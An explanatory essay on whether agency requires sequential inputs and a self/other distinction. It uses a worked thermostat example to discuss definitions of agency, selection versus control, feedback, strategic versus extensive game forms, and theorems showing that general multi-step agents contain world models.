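# Does agency require time? Sequential environments and the self/other distinction in learning agents

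## What is the claim that agency needs time and a self/other distinction?

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts in ways that can change them. Agency is the capacity to do this. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists apply the word "agent" to people, bacteria, robots and game-playing programs, and they disagree about many borderline cases.

One family of arguments ties agency to receiving inputs in sequence, where some inputs result from the agent's earlier actions and others would have come anyway. A system that learns to predict its inputs should therefore do better if it separates the changes it caused from those it did not. This is the self/other distinction, where "other" means the rest of the world rather than other minds. On this view, the system's model of itself develops from that distinction.

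*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) introduces the idea with weather prediction. A system that forecasts from past weather does not appear in its own data, because its outputs never return to it as input. If its outputs affect the world, they will cause part of its later input.

### A thermostat and the weather

A thermostat that reads two thermometers, one in the room and one outdoors, and can switch a heater on or off is an agent. Everything else, including the heater and the weather, is its environment. An action is a signal from the agent to the environment (here "on" or "off"), and an observation is a signal from the environment to the agent (here the two readings). The action is the signal, not its result. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth illustrate this with a program that buys household supplies, which may order twelve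 rolls of toilet paper and get none because the shop has run out.

The history is the ordered record of past actions and observations. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history. "Heater on whenever the room is below 19 degrees" is a policy, even though it uses only the latest temperature reading in the history.

Suppose that at each step the room loses a tenth of its difference from the outdoor temperature, and that the heater adds two degrees when it is on. Write T for the room temperature, W for the outdoor temperature and a for the action (1 for on, 0 for off):

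T(t+1) = T(t) − 0.1 × (T(t) − W(t)) + 2a(t)

With 18 degrees in the room and 8 outdoors, the next room reading is 19 if the heater is on and 17 if it is off. The heater does not affect the outdoor reading.

If each step also has a reward, such as minus the room's distance from 20 degrees, this becomes a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting over time. It has states, actions, rewards and a probability for every next state that depends only on the present state and the action. The two temperatures together can serve as the state if the next outdoor temperature depends only on the present one. Often an agent has no access to the full state. In the formal setup of *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), the environment's next state depends on its present state and the action, but the state is generally hidden and the agent receives only observations of it.

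*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) does not even use states. Given a set of actions and a set of observations, it defines an agent as a function from histories that end in an observation to probabilities over actions, and an environment as a function from histories that end in an action to probabilities over observations. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment. So the formalism takes the boundary between agent and environment as given. It does not specify which observations depend on the actions, and a learner has to find that out.

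### The argument in four premises

1. An agent's inputs come in an order.
2. Some later inputs depend on its earlier outputs and others do not.
3. A learner that predicts its inputs gains by telling the two apart.
4. That separation is the seed of a self-model: a state inside the system that represents the system's own actions, body or workings and that it uses for prediction or choice.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Poole and Mackworth describe agents as "situated in time", meaning that a command can depend only on inputs up to that moment. But inputs can arrive in order without that order affecting what the agent does. The 19-degree rule would work just as well on shuffled readings. *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* ranks systems by how much their handling of input changes over time, and its lowest class is reactive systems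 without memory, such as this thermostat. The later premises need a system with some memory, and they matter most where an action changes what the agent can achieve afterwards, as in control, rather than where the agent only selects the best item from a list.

Premise 2 is a fact about the world, not about the learner. A single input can combine the effects of the learner's actions with the effects of other causes. The room thermometer's reading, for example, depends on both the heater and the weather, so a learner has to separate the part of the reading it caused from the part it didn't.

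We can check premise 3 with arithmetic. Suppose the heater is on or off at random, with equal probability, while the room is at 18 degrees and the outdoor air is at 8. A predictor without access to the action minimizes its squared error by guessing 18 and is off by one degree every time, while a predictor with access makes no error. Ye calls the difference between the two squared errors "agency gain". Here it is 1 for the room thermometer and 0 for the outdoor one.

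With the 19-degree rule restored, the heater always comes on at 18 degrees, so a predictor with no access to the action can learn that 19 follows 18 on a day like this. The gain falls to zero, although the heater does exactly what it did before. Premise 3 therefore holds only where actions vary in ways the observations do not reveal, or where the predictor is too limited to work out the action.

Premise 4 is the biggest step in the argument, and its supporters defend versions of quite different strengths. *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing*, a post on the philosophy blog iCog, gives the strongest. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain works by predicting its input and reducing the error. On this theory the brain models the causes of its input, and the agent is one of those causes, so the post concludes that the brain requires a self-model. Schmidhuber, in *Driven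 by Compression Progress* (2008), argues only that a self-model is useful. The agent is involved in all of its own actions and inputs, so a system that compresses its whole history will benefit from an internal symbol for itself. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, are more cautious still, finding it plausible that systems which influence their environment, and which must model where their own actions come from, converge on a concept of self.

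The cautious version is better supported. To predict the room temperature, a learner needs the term 2a(t) in the equation above, but it doesn't have to represent the thermostat as a thing with a body, a rule and a location on the wall. The coefficient may be the beginning of a self-model, but many predictors could learn it without developing a fuller one.

### Four senses of "necessary"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "need". A writer who says that agency needs time, or the self/other distinction, may mean that nothing without it counts as an agent (necessity by definition). The writer may instead mean that no system can do well at some task without it, however the system came about (necessity for performance), or that no system can learn to do the task well from experience without it (necessity for learning). The weakest reading, which is hardly necessity at all, is that training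 or evolution tends to favour it. Schmidhuber's argument supports only this weakest reading.

In the thermostat example, the self/other distinction is unnecessary for performance but needed, in a modest form, for learning. The thermostat with the 19-degree rule keeps the room comfortable, although nothing inside it separates the heater's effect from the sun's. It can do this because an engineer made that distinction in advance. A learner that replaces the rule starts out not knowing which switch position warms the room. On a morning when the sun is coming up, the temperature rises in either position, so a learner that attributes each rise to its latest action may learn the wrong rule. It has to separate its own effect from the sun's somehow, even if only by trying both positions many times and averaging.

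### What the definitions build in

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions that they consider jointly necessary and sufficient. Individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help. Interactional asymmetry requires it to be an active source of what passes between it and the environment. Normativity requires it to regulate that exchange by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail for itself and not just for an onlooker. They try the conditions on five cases:

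| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Meets its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

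The asymmetry condition gave them the most trouble. They could not define it by who supplies the energy, since a gliding bird supplies very little and still steers. Statistical measures of influence did not work either: a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it follow almost the same path. Their answer is that an agent modulates the exchange, meaning that it changes the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other:

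dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions on their interaction. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third does not, because the agent's state alters some of those conditions over some interval T. The diver's muscles do this when they move the diver from solid ground into free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers often choose what to write as a changed condition and what as ordinary interaction, which allows for the view that agency depends on a frame of reference.

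This account requires time by definition, and Barandiaran and colleagues call its importance "evident, even trivial". They define an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on another in the network, supports another, and would run down if isolated. The network also adjusts its exchange with the environment in ways that help to keep it going. These processes cannot happen in a single instant. Regulation needs some delay between a disturbance and its correction, and adjusting the exchange is itself a change over time. The agent doesn't have to represent time or itself to do any of this; a cell, for example, separates itself from its environment by rebuilding its membrane.

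By this standard the thermostat is not an agent, because its owner chose the 19 degrees and its survival does not depend on them. It does qualify under a simpler test that Abel and colleagues suggest. In that test, an input-output system is an agent if and only if its observations can influence its actions (plasticity) and its actions can influence its observations (empowerment). Both definitions make time and some agent/environment boundary necessary, but because this necessity comes from the definitions, it is only as interesting as they are. Neither definition requires a learned self/other distinction.

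*Agency and the Successive Structure of Time-Consciousness* goes further and argues that agents must have ordered experience in any world with laws like ours. It imagines an investor, Abbott, who experiences his whole life at once. Abbott perceives every future price, but he also perceives every purchase as already under way, so he has nothing to deliberate about and no open future in which to intend anything. The paper adds that a being like Abbott could not exist in our universe, because causes and information run from past to future. The paper's claim is about subjects with experiences and felt intentions, so someone who accepts it can still call a bacterium an agent on other grounds. Premise 1 does not need so strong a claim, because it concerns the order of inputs, whether or not anyone experiences them.

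### Does an agent have to learn?

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) is unusually explicit in claiming that agency requires learning. Räz argues that agency requires control, and that an agent has control only if the mechanism behind the action belongs to the agent. A mechanism comes to belong to an agent only through learning. Räz accepts that newborn babies are therefore not yet agents.

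Räz tests the thesis on a small learning program in a game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program must move the same way to block it. At first the program picks each move with probability one half. Each successful block strengthens the connection between the arrow and the move that worked. Räz denies that the early moves are actions, because the designers and a random number generator account for them completely. After training, the probabilities reflect the program's own interactions with the attacker, and he is willing to call its moves rudimentary actions. Neither a defender hard-wired to block correctly from the start nor one that stays random qualifies.

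After 250 rounds the arrows reverse their meaning. The hard-wired defender drops from perfect success to zero and stays there. A slow-forgetting version of the learner falls from over 90% success to under 10%, then climbs back. But Räz shows that a defender can cope well with the reversal without learning if it has one more built-in rule (keep a response that earned a reward, otherwise switch). He still denies that this defender has agency, because its designers anticipated every situation. He requires the mechanism that produces the action to change through interaction, so it is not enough for the action to depend on history.

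That distinction is less sharp than it looks. The learner's designers fixed its starting weights and its learning rule, which together determine a probability for each move after every possible history. The learner therefore has a policy, just as the switching defender does. Räz grants that the learning rule is not up to the program and proposes handing more of the design over to it step by step. The two defenders then differ in how they produce their policies and how much their designers foresaw, which is a matter of degree. Räz also does not discuss the awkward case of a new machine that is given a copy of the trained weights and plays identically without having learned anything.

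He argues separately that learning is a practical necessity. In a maze task, a table that stores the best route for every possible arrangement of walls grows exponentially with the size of the maze, so he concludes that a designer has to build something that learns. The exponential growth rules out the table but leaves some other unlearned methods possible, such as a built-in search routine.

Even if Räz is right, he has connected agency to time, not to a model of the self. Learning depends on past experience, but his program only adjusts the links between arrows and moves. It doesn't predict the next arrow or represent itself.

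### Agency without a self-model

The bacterium in the table is another agent that acts in time but has no evident self-model. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that, for the bacterium, swimming up a chemical gradient amounts to a succession of changes in one concentration that vary with the rotation of its flagella. It has no access to its own movement through space.

Ye's experiments show this gap within a learning system. He trained a small neural network whose actions altered one of its input signals, and found that its predictions could compensate for its own actions even though it held no readable record of having just acted. A system can therefore use its actions to predict without representing itself as acting, which is a problem for any argument that moves directly from premise 3 to premise 4. A follow-up, *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* (2026), treats separating self from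 world as only the "entry condition" for a lasting self. It also requires that experiences the system caused change its later behaviour, and that this effect outlast the record of those experiences.

In some animals, the steps may even happen in the opposite order. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. Earlier researchers had recorded 109 of them in a worm that was held still, so it got no feedback from moving. The neurons still produced patterns of activity that match seven states of locomotion, such as going forward, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a minimal and largely preconfigured model of the worm's own movements, with little in it about the outside world. Recordings from a motionless animal cannot show that the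 worm uses these patterns for prediction or choice, as a full self-model would require. If it does, at least one animal starts life with a rough model of its own movements and does not need to learn which changes it caused before it can have one.

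## How does acting over time differ from solving a static problem?

Finding the shortest route on a fixed map is a static problem. A program can measure the routes in any order, and measuring one does not change the others. Driving is different because each turn changes which roads the driver can take next. The claim that agency needs time depends partly on how fundamental this difference is.

### Selection and control

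Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that "optimization" covers two things that people should distinguish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski objects that there are two very different types of space.

His example of selection is simulated annealing, a method for searching large sets of candidates. As Nikolaev and Jacobson explain in *Simulated Annealing*, the method accepts some changes that make the score worse, which lets it escape solutions that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. Suppose an engineer uses it to lay out a circuit board. The program generates a layout, scores it, then alters and rescores it, perhaps a million times. It can construct any candidate, a bad early layout does not lower the score of a later one, and the factory builds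 only the layout the program finally outputs.

His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies a single path. Each turn affects how close the missile will come to the target and which later turns could still reach it. The sensors give partial feedback during the flight, but the full result is known only at the end, when it is too late to change course.

This makes control much harder to measure. We can score the annealing program by comparing its output with a random layout, using the program's own scoring function. For the missile, we have to decide which other flights count as possible and what an unguided missile would have done. If nothing in the missile represents its goal, we also have to infer the goal. Two observers could make these choices differently and measure different amounts of control.

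Demski was responding to an essay on mesa-optimizers (optimizers that arise inside a trained system) that reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally through options. That rule excludes a bottle cap, as intended, but also a plant, which achieves complicated things in a complicated environment without any search that we know of. Demski thinks controllers become agent-like at some point before they contain a search.

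He offers no formal definition of the two types, and tries three criteria instead.

### Perfect feedback

A selection process can get a full evaluation of any candidate before committing to one, while a controller cannot. The difference is a matter of degree and depends on the resources each evaluation requires. If evaluations required no resources, a program could check every candidate and output the best. If a single evaluation required infinite resources, the program would have to output a good candidate without testing any, which is pure control.

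The criterion misclassifies some clear cases. Stochastic gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights using an error estimate from a small random batch of data. This feedback is noisy, but Demski still considers the method a selection process. Game-tree search is another problem case. Scoring a chess move exactly would mean working through every possible continuation, so a program searches some and estimates the rest. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer has perfect feedback on the temperature, yet it remains a controller.

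Chess programs also show how the two types combine. A program can consider a terrible move during its search and discard it, but every move it plays in the game matters and can't be taken back. The program is a controller with a selection process inside. Its search finds moves that do well in its model of the game, whereas its success as a controller depends on the real opponent. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and a territory, and thinks that people who mix up selection and control are confusing the two in the same way.

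### Choices that change later choices

The second criterion comes closest to defining a static problem. In selection, every option stays available and looking at one does not change how good another is, whereas in control, earlier choices can change which options are available later and how good they are.

The multi-armed bandit is the troublesome case here. A player repeatedly chooses which of several slot-machine arms to pull. Each arm has an unknown chance of paying out, which stays the same whatever the player does. By the second criterion this is selection, but Demski calls it control because the player keeps the winnings and losses from every pull.

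Suppose a player has 100 pulls on a slot machine with two arms, one that pays a coin 60% of the time and one that pays a coin 40% of the time. Splitting the pulls evenly to compare the arms earns 50 coins on average, ten fewer than pulling only the better arm. If the pulls were free tests and only the player's final recommendation mattered, the even split would cost nothing, provided that the player recommended the better arm.

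The bandit problem is a borderline case between static and sequential problems. Choosing the better arm is static, but deciding how to use 100 pulls is sequential because each result should influence the next pull and each pull reduces the number left.

The difference matters in practice for programs that play Go. Monte Carlo tree search estimates a move's value by simulating many continuations, so the program must keep choosing what to simulate next. Programmers had used bandit algorithms to make that choice. *Selecting Computations* (Hay and Russell, 2012) argues, as others had before, that it is better to treat this as a selection problem, because a simulated defeat does the player no harm and a simulation is valuable only if it improves the move the program finally makes. The methods derived from this view beat the bandit-based ones in one-shot decisions and in Go.

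Simulations still take computing time. Demski points out that a clever search has a controller's problem of its own, because each evaluation takes a lot of that time and the search cannot recover the time it used on a bad one. So searches and controllers can each contain the other.

### Offline and online

The third criterion works well for the bandit. An offline algorithm can produce millions of useless intermediate results as long as the last one is good, while an online algorithm has to perform acceptably at every step. Demski gives the example of a neural network that serves users on a live website. Its owner would hesitate to train it there by gradient descent, because performance can get much worse for a while before it improves.

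On this criterion, the same method can count as acting over time or as solving a static problem, depending on how it is used. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, began as a theory of agents that learn while they act, but engineers now often run it offline to produce an agent that they then deploy. Demski says this made him less surprised when simpler black-box optimization, which scores each candidate agent as a whole, beat reinforcement learning on some problems.

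He thinks this is the best of the three criteria, but evolution is a counterexample. Natural selection is clearly a selection process, yet it has no final output, and it has no trial phase because the organisms it tests are really living and dying. It also fails the second criterion in many cases, because a trait's value can depend on which other traits are common in the population.

Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation*, draws a related distinction that fits evolution better, between behaviour guided by predictions and behaviour selected for its results. Bacteria that develop antibiotic resistance are selective, and a hacker looking for a way into a secure system is predictive. This distinction doesn't line up with Demski's, because Douglas classes gradient descent as selective and tree search as predictive, while Demski calls both of them selection. One reader objected that gradient descent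 has no pool of competing candidates and so selects nothing, though others replied that it and natural selection are essentially the same.

Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two types of analysis rather than two types of object. We treat a training algorithm as control when we ask how its single output will perform in the world. We can also treat a controller as selection by looking inside it for beliefs and goals and turning its task into a mathematical optimization problem. He says he is "probably still somewhat confused" about this.

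A disagreement about careers suggests a more useful test than any of the three, which is whether an agent can try its options before any of them counts. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) describes a student who wants to run a large company. It suggests that the student first selects a plan and only later steers, as a chief executive does in keeping a company on course. A reader replied that choosing a career is still control, because the student gets to live only one. The reader's example of something closer to selection was a dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for a coach and enters a competition with the coach's favourite. The dancer can try all six before the competition, while the student has to rely on predictions.

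### Feedback

Flint's *Feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, in a way that moves the whole system towards a target in a wide variety of environments. The variety is essential to his argument because a car that travels one known route on an empty road can follow a fixed list of turns, which engineers call feed-forward control. Once there are other vehicles in unknown positions, the car has to respond to its sensors.

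The thermostat can show how much feedback is worth. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees and should be at 20 after two steps. It loses one degree in each step, and the heater adds two degrees in any step when it is on. Between the steps the thermostat observes whether the sun has come out, which happens on half of all mornings. Sunshine adds two degrees during the second step. Write a₁ and a₂ for the two commands (1 for on, 0 for off) and s for the sun (1 if it is out, 0 if not):

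final temperature = 16 + 2(a₁ + a₂) + 2s

Every fixed pair of commands misses 20 degrees by at least one degree on average. For instance, leaving the heater on throughout gives 20 degrees on a cloudy morning and 22 on a sunny one. But if the thermostat turns the heater on first and then leaves it on only when the morning is cloudy, the room reaches 20 every time.

Flint also describes more elaborate feedback, in which one loop runs inside another. A modern self-driving car searches for a plan by simulating the next few seconds or minutes, and it searches again as it moves and the traffic changes. Unlike a simple thermostat, the car has to predict a world that its own simulation will alter, because the result of the simulation affects how the car drives, and other drivers react to that.

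The car also separates perception from planning, first working out where the other vehicles are and then deciding what to do. Flint points out that a car could instead search for both answers at once, but it would have to store all its past sensor data and consider every combination of a plan and an explanation of that data. A thousand explanations and a thousand plans make a million combinations. He regards beliefs as a by-product of splitting the search in two.

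A system can respond to feedback without internal search. A tree regrows a lost limb and shifts its roots when its water source moves, and as far as Flint knows, it runs no internal search. Feedback requires time because a consequence has to return to the system that caused it, but the system does not have to distinguish that consequence from its other inputs. Flint's argument therefore supports the link between agency and time much better than the link between agency and a self/other distinction.

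A program can solve a static problem through a process that unfolds in time and corrects itself. Another essay by Flint, *The ground of optimization* (2020), defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even when something disturbs it. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone replaces the guess with another positive number halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414, much as builders repair a wall that someone has knocked down overnight. (Flint allows any number as the guess, but −1 leads to the negative root, and the program gets stuck if the guess is 0.)

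But time enters through the method, since the problem itself has no before or after. We can also set the derivative, 4x(x² − 2), to zero and solve by algebra, without a sequence of improving guesses.

### Turning a sequence into a single choice

In game theory, a sequential problem has a static equivalent. The extensive form of a game is a tree that shows who moves when and what each player has observed by then. The strategic form, or normal form, is a table. Each player chooses a complete strategy, which specifies a response to everything that might happen, and the table gives the result of each combination of strategies.

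For an agent acting alone, a strategy is a policy. The thermostat's two-step problem has eight:

| First step | Second step if sunny | Second step if cloudy | Final temperature if sunny | Final temperature if cloudy | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | On | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| On | On | On | 22 | 20 | 1 |
| On | Off | Off | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Off | On | On | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| On | On | Off | 22 | 18 | 2 |
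| Off | Off | On | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Off | On | Off | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Off | Off | Off | 18 | 16 | 3 |

In the original problem, the choices interact. On a sunny morning, the right second command is "off" if the heater was on during the first step and "on" if it was not. The table removes this interaction. A designer can evaluate its rows in any order, and evaluating one doesn't change the others, so choosing a policy is a static problem.

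Any sequential problem with a known model and a finite number of steps, actions and observations can be converted into a single choice among policies. This is a serious objection to the view that acting over time is fundamentally different from choosing. Letting a lone agent randomize doesn't weaken the objection, because a random mixture of policies can't do better on average than the best policy in the mixture.

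However, the table gets large quickly. Suppose there are two actions at each step and a binary observation after each action. A deterministic policy has one decision point at the first step, two at the second (one for each possible observation), four at the third, and so on. Over T steps, there are 2^T − 1 decision points. With two options at each, there are 2^(2^T − 1) policies.

| Steps | Decision points | Policies |
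|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 6 | 63 | about 9 × 10^18 |

A computer that evaluated a million policies a second would take 36 minutes to get through the five-step table and nearly 300,000 years for the six-step table.

These figures assume that observations and actions share a single clock, with each observation arriving before the next action, which is not true of every agent. They also count two policies as one if they differ only in situations that neither would bring about. A full policy specifies what to do even after histories that contain actions it would never take. Counted that way, the three-step problem has 21 decision points and about two million policies. Game theorists call the shorter table of 128 policies the reduced strategic form.

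### Where the time structure goes

To fill in the first row of the thermostat's table, we had to follow the room through the first step, the weather and the second step. The function that connects policies to outcomes still contains this sequence of events.

Knowing the order of events also makes the best policy far easier to find. Backward induction starts from the last decision, finds the better action after each possible history, and then does the same for the decision before it. The five-step problem has 341 histories at which the agent might have to act (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256), so backward induction needs 341 comparisons between two actions. Someone who had the table of 2.1 billion policies but not the order of events could not use this method.

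Some strategic-form games with several players can be solved by repeatedly deleting strategies that are never better than some alternative. *An extensive game as a guide for solving a normal game* proves that, for any game this method can solve, the calculation is equivalent to backward induction in some extensive game. The extensive game gives an order for the deletions, which the strategic form by itself does not.

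Whether the table loses anything more important than a convenient order is an old argument in game theory. Take a newcomer who is deciding whether to enter a market. If the newcomer stays out, the established firm earns 2. If the newcomer enters, the firm can fight, which costs both of them 1, or share the market, which earns both of them 1. The newcomer's payoff is first in each cell:

| | Firm would fight | Firm would share |
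|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Newcomer enters | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

In two cells of the table, neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. In one, the newcomer enters and the firm shares. In the other, the newcomer stays out because the firm would fight. The tree shows that this threat is not credible, because once the newcomer has entered, the firm does better by sharing. The table doesn't show who moves first, but it does show that sharing is never worse for the firm than fighting and is sometimes better, so someone with only the table could also reject the threat.

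According to the traditional view, the table always contains everything needed to solve the game. The usual argument for this, which Roger Myerson traces to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that rational players could choose their complete strategies before play begins. Quesada (2001), in *The normal form is not sufficient*, rejects this view. Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, give it considerable support. They accept that different trees can share one reduced table, but they identify a property of the tree's decision points, "strategic independence", which means roughly that a player can decide what to do there separately from what to do elsewhere. This property survives in the table, and they use it to reconstruct counterparts of the tree's parts and a version of the reasoning that rules out empty threats. A result about proper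 equilibrium also supports the traditional view. Theorists define proper equilibrium on the table alone, by assuming that players make worse mistakes much less often than milder ones, yet every proper equilibrium corresponds to sensible play at each point in every tree with that table.

For ideally rational players who know the game, the table preserves most of what matters. The case against it is stronger when the players have to learn. *On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* argues that the table is in general an inadequate representation, because learning and evolution behave differently in tables and trees. A small change to the dynamics leaves the overall pattern of behaviour intact in a typical table, but often changes it in games that come from trees.

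The market example suggests why. A learner gets no feedback from branches of the tree that nobody reaches, so as long as the newcomer stays out, experience gives the firm no reason to prefer fighting or sharing. Both strategies earn it 2 because both lead to the same event. The tree makes this tie unavoidable, but in the table it looks like a coincidence that an arbitrary small change to the numbers would remove.

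### Executing a policy and learning one

An agent that chooses its whole policy at once must still carry it out over time. The best policy in the thermostat's table depends on the sun, so the thermostat can't carry it out before observing the weather. Where there is something useful to observe along the way, good performance requires the agent to receive observations and act on them in order. This requirement is modest, because a device with three stored commands could meet it without deliberating, learning or separating its own effects from the sun's.

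A learner that starts without the model has a bigger problem because it has to fill in the last three columns of the table from experience. Each morning, it sees how one policy does in one kind of weather.

An ordered record makes this much more efficient. Suppose the learner turns the heater on, observes the sun and turns the heater off. If it records only which policy it was following and how far it missed, it has learned about one row. If it records each command and observation in order, it has learned about both of the rows that would have given the same commands on a sunny morning. The advantage grows quickly with the number of steps. In the five-step problem, one run settles the action at 5 of the 31 decision points and leaves 26 open, so the same run is evidence about 2^26 policies, or about 67 million. (This assumes that the environment responds in the same way to the same commands,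 whichever policy they come from.)

Learning can also make the choice between policies sequential again. In the table, every morning starts at 18 degrees. But if an overheated room leaves the walls warm until the next day, testing one policy changes the result of testing another. If the learner lets the pipes freeze and burst, it may not be able to test any more policies.

A good simulator removes these difficulties. Demski mentions training a neural network to control a robot inside a physics simulation, where the learner can try anything and start again. Learning then becomes selection, and the learner does not have to act in the real world. But somebody had to find out how the real world responds to the robot's motors before building the simulator, much as an engineer found out what the heater does before writing the 19-degree rule.

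Necessity for learning is therefore the sense of "necessary" that holds up best after the rewriting, but it applies only to a system that has no model of its environment and isn't given one. Such a system has to act, observe what follows and use the results in later choices. It doesn't have to use them to build a world model, which predicts the environment's next state from the present state and the action. It could instead store how well each command has worked after each history and repeat the best. A theorem about myopic agents, which optimize only the next step, shows that they can succeed without a world model.

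## Does success over many steps force an agent to model its world?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem concerns a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible, and concludes only that the regulator responds to each state with one definite action. The "model" is this assignment of actions to states, and it may assign the same action to every state. By this definition, a thermostat in a place that is always cold could leave its heater on permanently and count as a model of the climate. The theorem therefore does not prove that control requires a world model, although writers often cite it as proof.

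Richens and colleagues prove the stronger result that an agent must have a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of many-step goals, whereas a myopic agent need not have one. Their proofs suggest that the variety of goals matters more than time does, although the result looks like good evidence for the importance of time.

### Agents that can take on many goals

Their environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has a finite number of states, and the agent observes the current state exactly. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), or P for short. The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake traps it permanently. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities whose errors stay within some bound.

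The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, either now, at the next step, or eventually. These goals can be combined in sequence, such as a robot cleaning the kitchen and then returning to its charger, or as alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine through a series of actions or finds an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

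The agent's policy takes the goal as an extra input alongside the history. The agent's failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent's performance. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem requires the agent to meet this standard for every goal up to depth n. It assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

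### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a thermostat's heater lights with probability 0.7 when the thermostat sends "on" in a cold room. An observer can find this probability by giving the thermostat goals and watching which command it sends first for each one.

Each goal involves ten attempts to light the heater in a cold room, and there are two ways to succeed. If the first command is "on", the heater must light at most k times in the ten attempts. If the first command is "off", it must light more than k times. (The first command only registers the choice and does not count as an attempt.)

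| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better first command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Off |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Off |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | On |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | On |

As the observer raises k, an optimal agent switches from "off" to "on" at 7. The observer subtracts 0.5 from 7 and divides by ten to get an estimate of 0.65. More attempts would allow a finer estimate. A less than optimal agent also has to switch at 7 if its failure rate is below about 38%, because choosing the worse command at 6 or 7 would leave it with at most 62% of the best possible chance of success.

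By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the observer can recover the whole table of transition probabilities. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the result, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. In terms of depth, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
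|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 201 | 0.01 |

Halving the error takes about four times the depth. The agent in the third row has only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it can maintain that rate on goals of depth 501, its policy must still reflect the probabilities fairly accurately. In the last row, the error can be as large as the probability itself, so an agent at that depth need not distinguish an event that happens one time in a hundred from one that never happens.

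### Agents that care only about the next step

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. The missing bound could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate theorem about myopic agents, whose goals are always to be in some set of states immediately after the first action.

A table that lists the best action for each present state and each set of target states is enough to build an optimal myopic agent. The same table would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, because every action ties for best there. In such a world, any particular transition could have any probability from 0 to 1. An observer who has only the table can't rule out such a world, and therefore can't put any limit on any transition probability.

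The argument relies on the possibility of ties, where two actions are equally likely to achieve a goal. The designer's table does contain comparisons between actions. If the thermostat sends "on" whenever its goal is a warmer reading, then "on" must make a warmer reading at least as likely as "off" does. But the two could make it equally likely, so the observer can't tell whether the heater works. A myopic agent can choose perfectly even if its policy doesn't show that its actions have any effect.

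The table is much larger than a full world model, however. With 20 states there are about a million possible sets of targets, so the table needs about 21 million entries, while a full world model for 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and then inferred the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

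Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the goal depth an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4%. This is the same rate as in the theorem. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Asking the most experienced agents about goals of depth 600 reduced the error only to 0.031, presumably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own ignorance.

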